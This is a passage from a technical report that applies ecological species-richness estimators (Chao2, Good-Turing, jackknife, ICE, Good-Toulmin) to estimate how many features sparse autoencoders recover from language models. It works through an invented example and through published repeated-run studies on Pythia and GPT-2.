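| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27.4% | × 1.42 |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% | × 1.45 |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% | × 1.41 |

(The last column is calculated here.)

Skierś and colleagues emphasise the falling share. They interpret most of the extra capacity as having become unused entries, and they chose the smallest width as the most efficient. That choice is sensible for their purpose of finding useful directions for varying images.

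The number of active latents matters more for judging completeness than their share of the dictionary, and it shows no sign of levelling off. Each doubling of width added more active latents than the one before, from 731 at the first doubling to 2,705 at the last. The number grew as width to the power 0.52 (calculated here from the first and last rows). Any power law with an exponent below one makes the share fall steadily, so the drop from 73% to 14% would be expected even if wider dictionaries kept adding active latents without limit.

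The table can't rule out a ceiling either. A Michaelis-Menten curve through the first and last points levels off at about 11,000, but it fits badly, predicting about 6,150 active latents at width 16,384 instead of 4,488. Colling's guide also includes a more flexible form, the Weibull curve, $D = a(1 - e^{-(t/b)^c})$. With a ceiling of 40,000, it passes through the same two end points and stays within about 2% of the four counts between them. The power law, which has no ceiling, stays within about 3%. At the next doubling, the two would predict roughly 12,800 and 13,300 active latents, so an SAE twice as wide might not show whether there is a ceiling. All these fits were calculated for this report. A separate count in the same paper, also for monsters at width 2,048, gives 1,425 active latents instead of 1,497, which is a proportionally larger difference than the one between the two curves.

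We also can't treat 9,228 as a number of features. The widest dictionary had more latents than training gradients, so some latents may describe individual pairs of images. Skierś and colleagues also analysed the monster gradients with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, and only 74 directions passed their threshold. Thousands of latents in a space with so few important directions could be features in superposition, but they could equally be increasingly fine divisions of the same variation.

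### A case where the counts level off

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the task limits how many meaningful features there can be. They trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among four particular bits was odd, and a control signal indicated which task to do. They then trained SAEs with widths from half to 16 times the number of neurons, at several strengths of the sparsity penalty.

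With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept growing at every width they tried, which they attribute to the SAE splitting single features into finer ones. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. A count that keeps rising with width may therefore reflect a weak sparsity penalty rather than undiscovered features, and the same may be true of the ELROND counts. Skierś and colleagues kept 32 latents active per gradient throughout their sweep. Repeating it with, say, eight would show whether the growth depends on that number.

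The comparison is not quite like for like, though, because Bereska and colleagues did not count distinct latents. They calculated each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation and took the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$F_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

This "effective" number equals the plain count if all latents are equally active, and gives little weight to rare ones. If 100 latents share 99% of the activation and 10,000 others share the remaining 1%, the effective number is about 111 (calculated here). In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active but the effective number was 5,600. It levelled off after about 20,000 text samples. Such a plateau is good evidence that the number of common features has stabilised, but the number of rare ones could still be growing. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure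 to compare networks, not as a literal count.

### The first attempt to find the right width

Researchers have hoped to learn the number of features from a series of dictionaries since SAEs were first used on language models. In 2022 Lee Sharkey and colleagues, then at the AI company Conjecture, built artificial activations from 512 known features in 256 dimensions and trained SAEs of many widths on them. They found three candidate signals for identifying the right width without knowing the true number of features.

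Dead latents almost never appeared until the dictionary was larger than the true number of features. Another sign of a suitable width was that the loss hardly changed over a range of sparsity penalties. The final test compared each dictionary with the larger ones by averaging the best cosine match for each latent. This average was expected to peak at the right width, because there are many possible wrong dictionaries and only one right one.

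On a real language model with 31 million parameters, the signals were inconsistent. Even the largest dictionary, with 102,400 entries, had no dead latents, which suggests the model had more than 100,000 features, or over 400 for each of its 256 dimensions. The loss dropped sharply at a width of about 1,000 and had a flat region near 32,000, but no clear peak. The average similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, which was too low to identify any width. The researchers called the evidence for more than 100,000 features very weak and presented their work as an interim report.

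One commenter also pointed out that real activations are noisy, and that an SAE can use up many latents fitting noise unless it has enormous amounts of data. He suggested trying the method on data with obviously few features, such as a dozen clusters of points, to see whether it would still find thousands. Sharkey replied that the reported losses came from the training data and that too little data probably explained some of the results. Another commenter noticed that in the artificial data, similarity between dictionaries seemed to peak at half the true width. A dictionary that is too small may learn only the most common features, which every larger dictionary also contains, so relying on the third signal could end a search too early.

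Dead latents have also been an unreliable sign in later work that a dictionary is too large. In the ELROND sweep, 27% of the latents in the 2,048-entry dictionary were unused, yet the widest dictionary had more than six times as many active latents as that one.

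## Estimating unseen features from rarely seen ones

A feature found in all ten runs of a search would almost certainly turn up in an eleventh, so it doesn't help estimate what the ten runs missed. A feature found in only one run was nearly missed, and the search probably missed others like it. Most estimators of unseen features are therefore based on the numbers of features found once (singletons) or twice (doubletons), not on the common ones. Unlike curve fitting, these estimators start from a model of the sampling, so a researcher can work out when they fail and whether they then overestimate or underestimate.

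To compare them, take an invented search in which ten runs found 1,000 distinct features.

| Runs containing the feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 120 | 50 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 90 | 580 |

The ten runs found 7,735 features, an average of 773.5 per run, counting each feature once for every run that contains it. A ten-run search would miss a feature with a 90% chance of appearing in any one run about once in ten billion searches, but would miss one with a 10% chance in 35% of searches.

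### Comparing two runs

The simplest estimator, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist nets some fish, marks them, puts them back and later nets a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the population. Training runs need no marks, because the matching rule shows which features the runs share. If the runs found $n_1$ and $n_2$ features, the estimated total is

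$$\hat{S} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{\text{overlap}}$$

Suppose the first two runs found 774 and 773 features, with 706 in common, which is about average for a pair of runs in this table. The estimate is 774 × 773 / 706, or 847. The two runs found 841 distinct features between them, so by this estimate they missed only about six, but the other eight runs found 159 more.

The formula assumes that a feature's chance of appearing in one run is unrelated to its chance of appearing in the other. In the invented search, most features turn up nearly every time, so the overlap is large and the search looks almost complete. Features that are easy for one SAE to learn tend to be easy for another trained with the same recipe, so a researcher who compares two seeds should expect to underestimate the total.

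### One feature per draw, or many

To use more than two runs, she needs a model of what one sampling unit contains. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought ecologists' estimators to software testing, where two models apply. A fuzzer is a program that looks for bugs by feeding random inputs to other software. Each input follows exactly one path through the software, just as each trapped butterfly belongs to one species. The classical multinomial model fits paths because every draw produces one type, and the probabilities of all the types add up to 1. But each input also executes many statements, so the classical model is wrong for statements.

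Activations resemble the statements. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, an average token activated up to 300 latents. A researcher could apply the classical model to such data by treating every firing as a separate draw, but 100 tokens would then count as up to 30,000 draws, and her confidence intervals would be far too narrow.

The Bernoulli product model, the most widely used feature allocation model, fits better. It gives each feature its own detection probability $p_i$, and every unit contains the feature with that probability, independently of the other units and of the other features. The number of units that contain feature $i$, out of $m$, then follows a binomial distribution:

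$$P(Y_i = k) = \binom{m}{k} p_i^k (1-p_i)^{m-k}$$

The probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. Their sum, $W$, is the average number of features in a unit, which is 773.5 in the invented search.

Real features often occur together, which violates the assumption that they appear independently of one another. Co-occurrence doesn't change the expected values of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, which depend only on each feature's own detection probability, but it does make the counts vary more from search to search. Dependence between units, such as neighbouring tokens in a document, is a more serious problem.

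### What the next unit will add

The slope at the end of the saturation curve, $Q_1/m$, is the Good-Turing estimator of how many new features the next run will add. According to the statistician I. J. Good, Alan Turing devised it while breaking Enigma codes. If the search had eleven runs instead of ten, a feature found in exactly one run (a singleton) would be equally likely to be in any of them, so on average an eleventh of the singletons would be new in the last run. The researcher does not know how many singletons an eleven-run search would have, so she takes a tenth of the singletons in her ten runs, which is $Q_1/m$, and estimates 12 new features. Dividing by the 773.5 features in an average run gives a missing mass of 1.55%.

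The estimate is slightly too high, because it measures the step from nine runs to ten and the next step will be smaller. Böhme gives a correction, which multiplies the estimate by

$$\frac{m\hat{Q}_0}{m\hat{Q}_0 + Q_1}$$

where $\hat{Q}_0$ is an estimate of the number of unseen features. With the value of 130 derived below, the factor is 0.92, so the prediction falls to 11 new features and the missing mass to 1.42%. With thousands of units the correction hardly matters.

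Ayed and colleagues proved that, under the Bernoulli product model, the mean squared error of $Q_1/m$ is never more than

$$\frac{W^2}{m^2} + \frac{2m+1}{m(m+1)}\,W$$

They also showed that no estimator can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor as $m$ grows. For 10,000 independent tokens with 300 active features each, the typical error is at most about 0.25 new features per token. If each token had one feature, it would be at most 0.014. The guarantee is of little use with only ten runs. For the invented search it allows an error of 78 around an estimate of 12, though the real error is probably far smaller than the worst case. (These figures are calculated here from the bound.)

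The missing mass shrinks towards zero as the search goes on, so even an estimator that always returns zero will eventually have a small absolute error. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models*, therefore studied the ratio of the estimate to the truth, and proved that no estimator makes this ratio converge to 1 for every set of detection probabilities. The Good-Turing estimator makes it converge to 1 when the probabilities have a heavy tail that falls roughly as a power law. Michaud and colleagues assumed a power law for neural features, so this condition may hold, but that is an assumption about features nobody has seen.

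### Chao's estimators

Good-Turing measures how often unseen features occur. To estimate how many there are, a researcher also needs to know how rare they are. She can estimate this by comparing the number of features seen exactly once with the number seen exactly twice. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) traces the method to an inequality that Anne Chao derived in 1987 for capture-recapture studies with many capture occasions.

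Suppose for the moment that all the rare features have the same detection probability $p$, and write $o$ for the odds, $p/(1-p)$. From the binomial formula, the expected counts have the ratios

$$\frac{Q_1}{Q_0} = m\,o, \qquad \frac{Q_2}{Q_1} = \frac{m-1}{2}\,o$$

The researcher can observe $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, so she can get $o$ from the right-hand ratio. In the invented search, 50/120 = 4.5 × $o$, so the odds are 0.093 and a rare feature has about an 8.5% chance of appearing in a run. The left-hand ratio then gives the number of unseen features as 120/(10 × 0.093), or about 130. Combining the two steps gives the estimator called Chao2:

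$$\hat{S}_{\text{Chao2}} = S_{\text{found}} + \frac{m-1}{m}\,\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

The estimated total is 1,130. Chao1 is the counterpart for classical data, where each draw yields one type. It has the same form, but replaces $m$ with $n$, the number of draws, and replaces $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ with $f_1$ and $f_2$, the numbers of types drawn exactly once and exactly twice.

If there are no doubletons, the formula would divide by zero, and ecologists use

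$$\hat{S}_{\text{Chao2}} = S_{\text{found}} + \frac{m-1}{m}\,\frac{Q_1(Q_1-1)}{2}$$

The Chao2 estimate is very unstable when doubletons are scarce. With 120 singletons and one doubleton in ten runs, it is 6,480 unseen features, and one more doubleton would halve it.

The estimate depends on the square of the number of singletons, so matching errors also have a large effect. In the earlier table of four runs, correct matching gives an estimate of 0.5 unseen features and a total of 10.5. One missed match raises the estimate to 3 unseen features and the total to 14. One false match removes both singletons, and the estimated total falls to the 9 features found.

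### Why unequal probabilities make the figure a lower bound

Real detection probabilities differ, so the odds vary from feature to feature. Let $w_i = (1-p_i)^m$ be the chance that all $m$ runs miss feature $i$, and $o_i$ its odds. The expected counts are then

$$E[Q_0] = \sum_i w_i, \qquad \frac{E[Q_1]}{m} = \sum_i w_i o_i, \qquad \frac{2E[Q_2]}{m(m-1)} = \sum_i w_i o_i^2$$

According to the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

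$$\Big(\sum_i w_i o_i\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i w_i o_i^2\Big)$$

In other words, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Substituting the expected counts and rearranging gives

$$E[Q_0] \ge \frac{m-1}{m}\,\frac{E[Q_1]^2}{2E[Q_2]}$$

The right-hand side is Chao's estimate, so the true number of unseen features is at least that large on average. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) gives the same argument for Poisson-distributed counts.

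The two sides are equal when every feature has the same odds, but in practice a weaker condition is enough. Böhme reports a later result by Chao and colleagues that the estimator is unbiased if the undetected features and the singletons have approximately equal detection probabilities. Common features can have any probabilities, since their $w_i$ is almost zero and they add almost nothing to the sums.

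When rare features differ in how likely they are to appear, the bound can be very loose. Suppose that 200 features each have a 10% chance of appearing in a run. Ten runs will miss about 70 of them, and the formula also gives 70 when applied to the expected counts. Now add 10,000 features that each have a 0.1% chance. The runs will miss about 9,970 features in total, but the formula gives only 358. The added features contribute about 99 singletons and less than half a doubleton, so nearly all the doubletons come from the original 200. The formula therefore treats all the unseen features as much easier to find than most of them are.

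The capture-recapture estimate was low for the same reason, since Chao2 reduces exactly to $n_1 n_2/\text{overlap}$ when there are two runs of equal size. Using ten runs reduces the problem, because the features that all ten runs miss are more alike than the features that both of two runs miss.

Böhme describes an improved version that also uses the features found three and four times to detect some of this variation. Its correction raises the total for the invented search by about 20, to 1,150, which is still a lower bound.

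The inequality concerns expected counts, so a single estimate can be too high. In one of Böhme's tests, a fuzzer had found 4,944 paths through an image library after 12 hours, 447 of them once and 70 twice. Chao1 then gives a total of about 6,370 (calculated here from the counts), but after a week the fuzzer had found only 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The estimate at 24 hours was about 5,200, which was too low. These errors probably arose partly because this fuzzer adjusts its search based on which inputs have reached new paths, so its detection probabilities do not stay constant. Over ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs, Böhme found that the estimates could be biased in either direction, but the bias shrank as the search continued.

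### Jackknife and coverage estimators

The jackknife estimates the number of unseen features from the effect of leaving out one run. It assumes that the shortfall, the number of features still missing after $m$ runs, is roughly $a/m$ for some constant $a$, so that doubling the effort halves it. The $m$-th run then reduces the shortfall by

$$\frac{a}{m-1} - \frac{a}{m} = \frac{a}{m(m-1)}$$

On average, leaving out one run loses $Q_1/m$ features. Setting the two equal gives $a = (m-1)Q_1$, so the number still missing is

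$$\frac{a}{m} = \frac{m-1}{m}\,Q_1$$

For the invented search this is 108, and the total is 1,108. The second-order jackknife allows the shortfall to have a term in $1/m^2$ as well, which brings in the doubletons:

$$\hat{S}_{\text{jack2}} = S_{\text{found}} + \frac{2m-3}{m}\,Q_1 - \frac{(m-2)^2}{m(m-1)}\,Q_2$$

This gives 1,168. Both versions have an upper limit because the singletons are among the features already found. The first-order estimate is always less than twice the number found, and the second-order estimate is always less than three times that number.

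Coverage estimators start from the missing mass. If the found features account for a share $C$ of all occurrences, and all features are equally common, the found features are also a share $C$ of all features, so the total is the number found divided by $C$. In the invented search, $C$ is 98.4%, so the estimated total is 1,016. This is too low because the common features account for most of the occurrences. *Richness Estimation and Completeness*, a guide to ecological software, describes how the ACE estimator avoids this problem by separating rare species from abundant ones and applying the coverage calculation only to the rare ones. ICE is the version for incidence tables.

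If "rare" means found in at most five runs, the rare group has 245 features and 510 finds, 120 of which are singletons. Its coverage is 1 − 120/510, or 76.5%, and 245/0.765 is 320, so about 75 rare features are unseen. ICE then adds $(Q_1/C)\,\gamma^2$ for variation within the group, where

$$\gamma^2 = \frac{S_{\text{rare}}}{C}\cdot\frac{m}{m-1}\cdot\frac{\sum k(k-1)Q_k}{\left(\sum kQ_k\right)^2} - 1$$

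The sums cover only the rare group, and a negative result counts as zero. Here $\gamma^2$ is 0.34, which adds 54 features, for a total of 1,129. With a cutoff of three runs instead of five, the total is 1,137.

The estimates for ten runs all lie between 1,108 and 1,168, but their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. They use much the same counts, and all would be too low if there were many very rare features. In the population that Ayed and colleagues simulated, 250 units would find only about 430 of the 100,000 features. The first-order jackknife would estimate a total of about 770 from the expected counts, the second-order jackknife 1,060, and Chao2 1,900, which is only about 2% of the true total (all calculated here from the simulation's probabilities).

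### Predicting what more effort would find

A prediction about the next ten runs is safer than an estimate of the total, since features too rare to appear in those runs do not affect it. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story of the naturalist Corbet, who spent two years in the early 1940s trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. The answer, in the form that Good and Toulmin later gave it, is an alternating sum: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which comes to 75. If the additional effort is $t$ times the original effort, the general formula is

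$$\hat{U}(t) = Q_1 t - Q_2 t^2 + Q_3 t^3 - Q_4 t^4 + \dots$$

For ten more runs of the invented search, $t$ is 1 and the sum is −430, which is impossible for a count of new features. If a feature has detection probability $p$, it should add $(1-p)^m - (1-p)^{2m}$ to the expected number of new finds, but it adds $(1-p)^m - (1-2p)^m$ to the expected sum (derived here from the binomial formula). The two are close when $p$ is small, so the formula suits features that appear in a small share of the units. When $p$ is 1 and $m$ is 10, the correct contribution is 0 and the formula gives −1. The 580 features found in every run therefore take 580 off the total, although none of them can be new. A table of training runs is likely to have many such features, while a table of tokens has few.

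One remedy is to give the later terms less weight. Efron and Thisted's method sets the weight of term $i$ at $t = 1$ to the chance of getting at least $i$ heads in $k$ tosses of a fair coin. With six tosses, it predicts 87 new features in ten more runs, and with four, 86. Böhme's formula, which builds on Chao's estimate of the number unseen, predicts 76. Its prediction can never exceed Chao's estimate, which is 130 here, so it tends to be too low over long ranges.

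When the total search effort more than doubles, the powers of $t$ can make the estimate unstable even if every feature is rare. For Corbet, six more years of trapping would have made $t$ equal to 3. He had caught six species fifteen times each, and their term alone would be 6 × 3¹⁵, or about 86 million species. Cutting the series off at a fixed point doesn't solve the problem, but Orlitsky and colleagues showed that averaging over a random cutoff does, because the errors from different cutoffs partly cancel. Efron and Thisted's weights are one example of this averaging.

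With $n$ original draws, the mean squared error of these smoothed estimators is at most about $n^{-1/t}$, where an error of 1 means being wrong by as much as the number of additional draws. Orlitsky and colleagues also proved that no method can do better than $n^{-c/t}$ for some constant $c$, so $t can grow only in proportion to $\log n$ if the error is to stay small. Similar results hold for both the classical model and the Bernoulli product model.

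The logarithm grows so slowly that more sampling extends the range very little. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14 and that of a trillion is about 28, so a million times as much data only doubles the range. For ten runs, the logarithm is 2.3. Even these limits are too high in practice, because at $t = \log n$ the error is only guaranteed to be below about 0.37, while always guessing half the largest possible number gives an error of at most 0.25. A researcher with ten runs should probably not predict beyond ten more.

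These guarantees also require detection probabilities to stay constant. One minute into a fuzzing campaign, Böhme predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.5% of the program's statements by the tenth minute, and it covered 70.5%. At ten minutes he predicted 71.7% coverage by the fifteenth minute, but coverage reached 83.3% because the fuzzer had adapted its search.

A comparable guarantee for the total requires assuming a minimum detection probability, because otherwise there could always be more features that are too rare to find. Rajaraman and colleagues assumed that every type has a probability of at least $1/k$. With at least $k$ draws, Chao's estimator then has a smaller worst-case error than a count of the types found, but with far fewer draws it is hardly better. Neural features have no obvious minimum probability, and if Olah is right about very rare features, the number of draws may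 be far below $k$.

| Estimator | Input needed | Quantity estimated | Main assumption | Invented search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | Sizes of two runs and their overlap | Total features | Chances of detection in the two runs are unrelated | 847 |
| Good-Turing | $Q_1$, $m$ and total finds | New features in the next unit, or missing mass | Independent units, constant probabilities | 12 new, or 1.55% |
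| Chao1 | $f_1$, $f_2$, $n$ | Lower bound on the total | One type per draw | Does not apply |
| Chao2 | $Q_1$, $Q_2$, $m$ | Lower bound on the total | Independent units, constant probabilities | 1,130 |
| Jackknife, first and second order | $Q_1$, $m$; also $Q_2$ for second order | Total features | Shortfall falls as $1/m$, with a $1/m^2$ term for second order | 1,108 and 1,168 |
| ICE | Counts of all rare features | Total features | Unseen features resemble the rare group | 1,129 |
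| Good-Toulmin, smoothed | $Q_1$, $Q_2$, $Q_3$ and so on | New features from $t$ times the effort | Constant probabilities, $t$ at most about $\log n$ | 87 in ten more runs |

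## What repeated training runs show

In the invented search, 58% of the features found turned up in all ten runs. Real SAEs can agree much less. Published comparisons of repeated runs include enough data to try several of the estimators, and the results depend heavily on how the SAEs were trained.

### Nine runs on Pythia

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ most active latents on each token. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their random starting weights. Two runs shared 42% of their latents.

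They then trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine, and matched all 36 pairs. For each group size from two to nine, they took every group of runs, treated each member in turn as the base, and calculated the share of the base's latents with no match in the rest of the group. The average share was 58% with two runs and about 35% with nine. A power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero.

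Two SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, agreed even less, sharing only 30% of their latents. On Pythia, agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose used wider dictionaries or a larger $k$, and rose when they trained the SAEs for longer. It was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier researchers had found that ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents, although those dictionaries were smaller.

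Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local minima, so training from different starting weights can reach different solutions. In the later conference version of the paper, they add that TopK may make this worse because it is discontinuous, so a small change in the input can switch a latent off completely.

Some of the unshared latents have good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest equivalent in the other run had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to it and responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose chose this atypical pair to show a strong contrast. Most latents with low similarity had low or average scores, and latents found in more runs tended to score higher. Still, anyone who trains a single SAE on this layer will probably miss some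 features that a person could understand.

### Applying the estimators to the nine runs

The estimates below are calculated here from Paulo and Belrose's percentages. They assume that matching is transitive.

If two runs of 32,768 latents share 42% of them, capture-recapture gives an estimate of 32,768/0.42, or about 78,000 features in total. The two runs contain about 52,000 distinct features, which would leave about 26,000 unseen. But if 35% of each run's latents have no match in the other eight runs, then the nine runs contain 9 × 0.35 × 32,768, or about 103,000, latents that appear in only one run, which is already more than the estimated total.

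The unshared shares also give the steps of the saturation curve. Let $u_m$ be the average share of a run's latents that have no match in $m-1$ other runs. The $m$-th run then adds $32{,}768 \times u_m$ new features on average, so the number found in nine runs is

$$D(9) = 32{,}768 \times (1 + u_2 + u_3 + \dots + u_9)$$

Paulo and Belrose give only $u_2$ (0.58) and $u_9$ (0.35) in their text, but on a rarefied curve each drop is no larger than the one before, so the total must be between about 132,000 and 155,000. By the Good-Turing estimator, the missing mass is 35% of the next run's latents, so a tenth run would add about 11,500 new features.

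For Chao2 we also need the doubletons. In a group of eight runs, a doubleton looks like a singleton if the run left out is one of the two that contain it. Averaging over all the groups gives

$$Q_2 = 36 \times 32{,}768 \times (u_8 - u_9)$$

Paulo and Belrose show $u_8$ on a graph but don't state its value, so we have to assume a size for the drop. If the fall from 58% to 35% were spread evenly over the seven steps, the drop would be 3.3 percentage points, which is the most it can be. A power law that passes through both figures and falls to zero gives a drop of about 1.4 points, and one that levels off above zero gives a smaller drop.

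| Assumed drop from eight runs to nine | Doubletons | Unseen features by Chao2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 2,900 | 1,600,000 |
| 0.5 points | 5,900 | 800,000 |
| 1 point | 11,800 | 400,000 |
| 1.4 points | 16,500 | 290,000 |
| 3.3 points (the maximum) | 38,800 | 120,000 |

An error of a quarter of a percentage point could therefore change the estimate by 800,000 features, and the published figure of 35% is approximate. Matching errors matter about as much. Suppose the drop is half a point, but a tenth of the singletons are really matching pairs that the rule missed. Correcting them would cut the estimate from 800,000 to about 350,000.

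The estimators also disagree. With a drop of half a point, the first-order jackknife gives 92,000 unseen features, the second-order jackknife gives 168,000, and Chao2 gives 800,000. In the invented search, the three estimators' totals were within about 6% of one another.

The shape of the curve is a more basic problem. If the unshared share levels off at, say, 30%, every new run will add nearly 10,000 features. A finite list of features with fixed detection probabilities can't produce such a curve, because a long enough search would find them all. The curve might bend downwards after more runs, which nine runs are too few to show, or some latents might not be draws from a fixed list. Dead latents may be an example. Paulo and Belrose calculated the share over all latents, and a latent that stopped firing early in training would probably stay close to its random starting direction and match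 nothing in any other run.

An undated post by EleutherAI, the research group both authors belong to, describes what appears to be the same setup but gives different results. Two runs shared 53% of their latents. Adding a third reduced the percentage of the first run's latents that appeared in no other run from 47% to 35%, the level the paper reports after nine runs. Neither source explains the difference. If the other two runs behaved like the first, the estimated total is 62,000 from two runs and 93,000 from three (calculated here). As in the paper's data, extra runs raised both the estimate and the number found, as happens when a lower bound is loose.

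The missing counts can be computed because Paulo and Belrose have released the trained SAEs. According to EleutherAI, the Hungarian algorithm takes about eight hours to match two dictionaries of 131,000 latents, and its running time grows with the cube of the width. Matching all 36 pairs of dictionaries a quarter as wide, by both encoder and decoder, should therefore take roughly nine hours.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

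Gerasimov and colleagues trained many more SAEs, enough to estimate each latent's probability of reappearing. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. About 52% of one run's latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Relatively few were in between. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

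These figures make the search look nearly complete, but they describe the latents in a typical run, and a feature that seldom appears is unlikely to be in that run. Each run has about 1,600 latents that reappear in at most 5% of the others. If a feature turns up in at most one run in twenty, there must be at least twenty such features for each one that a typical run contains, which makes at least 32,000. By the same reasoning there are only about 9,000 features that reappear in at least 95% of runs. Adding those in between gives a total of at least 47,000, whereas capture-recapture with a 75% overlap gives 22,000. (These figures are calculated here and assume that each latent is a draw from a fixed list of features.)

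A claim of completeness is easier to defend if it covers only features that the recipe finds fairly often. From their pool of merged latents, Gerasimov and colleagues selected the 16,384 most likely to reappear. In the example they show, all of these had a reappearance probability of roughly 0.3 or more. If a feature has a 30% chance of appearing in each run, the chance that ten independent runs all miss it is less than 3%. A researcher with ten runs could therefore claim to have found nearly all the features that this recipe finds at least 30% of the time, even without knowing how many rarer ones exist.

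The number of features that rarely reappear also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer at the same width.

| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs | Minimum number of rarely reappearing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% | 9,200 |
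| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% | 11,100 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% | 17,400 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% | 32,100 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% | 38,700 |

(The last column is calculated here as above. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.)

GPT-2 is the same in every row, so the difference between 1,000 and 38,700 comes from the SAEs. Changing the training recipe can therefore alter a richness estimate more than any refinement of the statistics. The low estimate for ReLU SAEs does not mean that they miss fewer features. They explained the least variance, and a recipe that finds the same features in every run may also consistently miss others.

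In layer 4 of GPT-2, the share of latents that rarely reappeared fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionary's width rose from 16,384 to 65,536, but in layer 7 of Pythia-160M it rose from 6% to 47%. Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries agree less therefore does not always hold. Longer training helped, but in the main setting on GPT-2 the share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

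### Different descriptions of the same region

In these estimates, every unmatched latent counts as evidence of more features to find. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many unstable latents (those that reappear in at most 5% of runs) respond to spelling, such as words containing "cran" or starting with "Tor". The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable latents (those that reappear in at least 95% of runs). The word "phrase" appears in 4.1% of explanations for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 distinguished the two kinds with 88% accuracy in a test of 100 latents.

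The unstable latents also contribute little individually. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of latents and measured the effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's prediction of the next token. Because unstable latents fire less often, they switched off four times as many of them as stable ones, but this still did much less damage. The measurements are averages over ordinary text, so they don't rule out an unstable latent that matters a great deal in a rare situation.

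Unstable latents seldom match one by one across runs, but different runs place them in similar parts of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents described those of other runs almost as well as the other runs' own main directions did. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors worked nearly as well on another. Two runs may therefore represent the same region using different axes.

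If so, many singletons are not separate features that the other runs missed. Suppose nine runs each use 1,000 latents to describe the same region, and no latents match across runs. The incidence table would have 9,000 singletons and no doubletons, and Chao2 would give an estimate of about 36 million unseen features (calculated here), even though every run had covered the region.

Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of the features that the SAEs had blurred together in their synthetic data, where 20 of the 100 true features lay in one plane. They took examples in which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the stable latents' contributions from the activations, and clustered what was left. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the original latents were. But the method required knowing how many features to look for, and the researchers present it as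 a diagnostic for the synthetic case. The result suggests that a feature without a matching latent may still be recoverable from the data.

The regions in GPT-2 are much larger than a plane. Their size can be measured by effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors uses. The unstable latents have an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of a possible 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents (calculated here from the published ratios). A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of arbitrary vectors, so some of the overlap between runs must be due to chance. A region that large also has room for many real features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises from an arbitrary choice of axes.

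They also found evidence that the unstable directions are useful. They built an SAE from the features most likely to reappear and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. Its reconstruction was nearly as good as the original SAEs', but during training some of its latents shifted towards directions less likely to reappear. An SAE built from the least likely features did worse than one trained for the same time from random weights. It would therefore be unwise to count each unstable latent as a feature or to discard them all. A researcher could instead list the stable features and report the size of the region that the unstable ones share.

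### Why some latents reappear

In ecology, a species usually goes unseen because it is rare, but features that one run finds and another misses aren't necessarily rare in the text. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired least often tended to be unshared, but a significant number of unshared latents fired more often than latents found in all nine runs.

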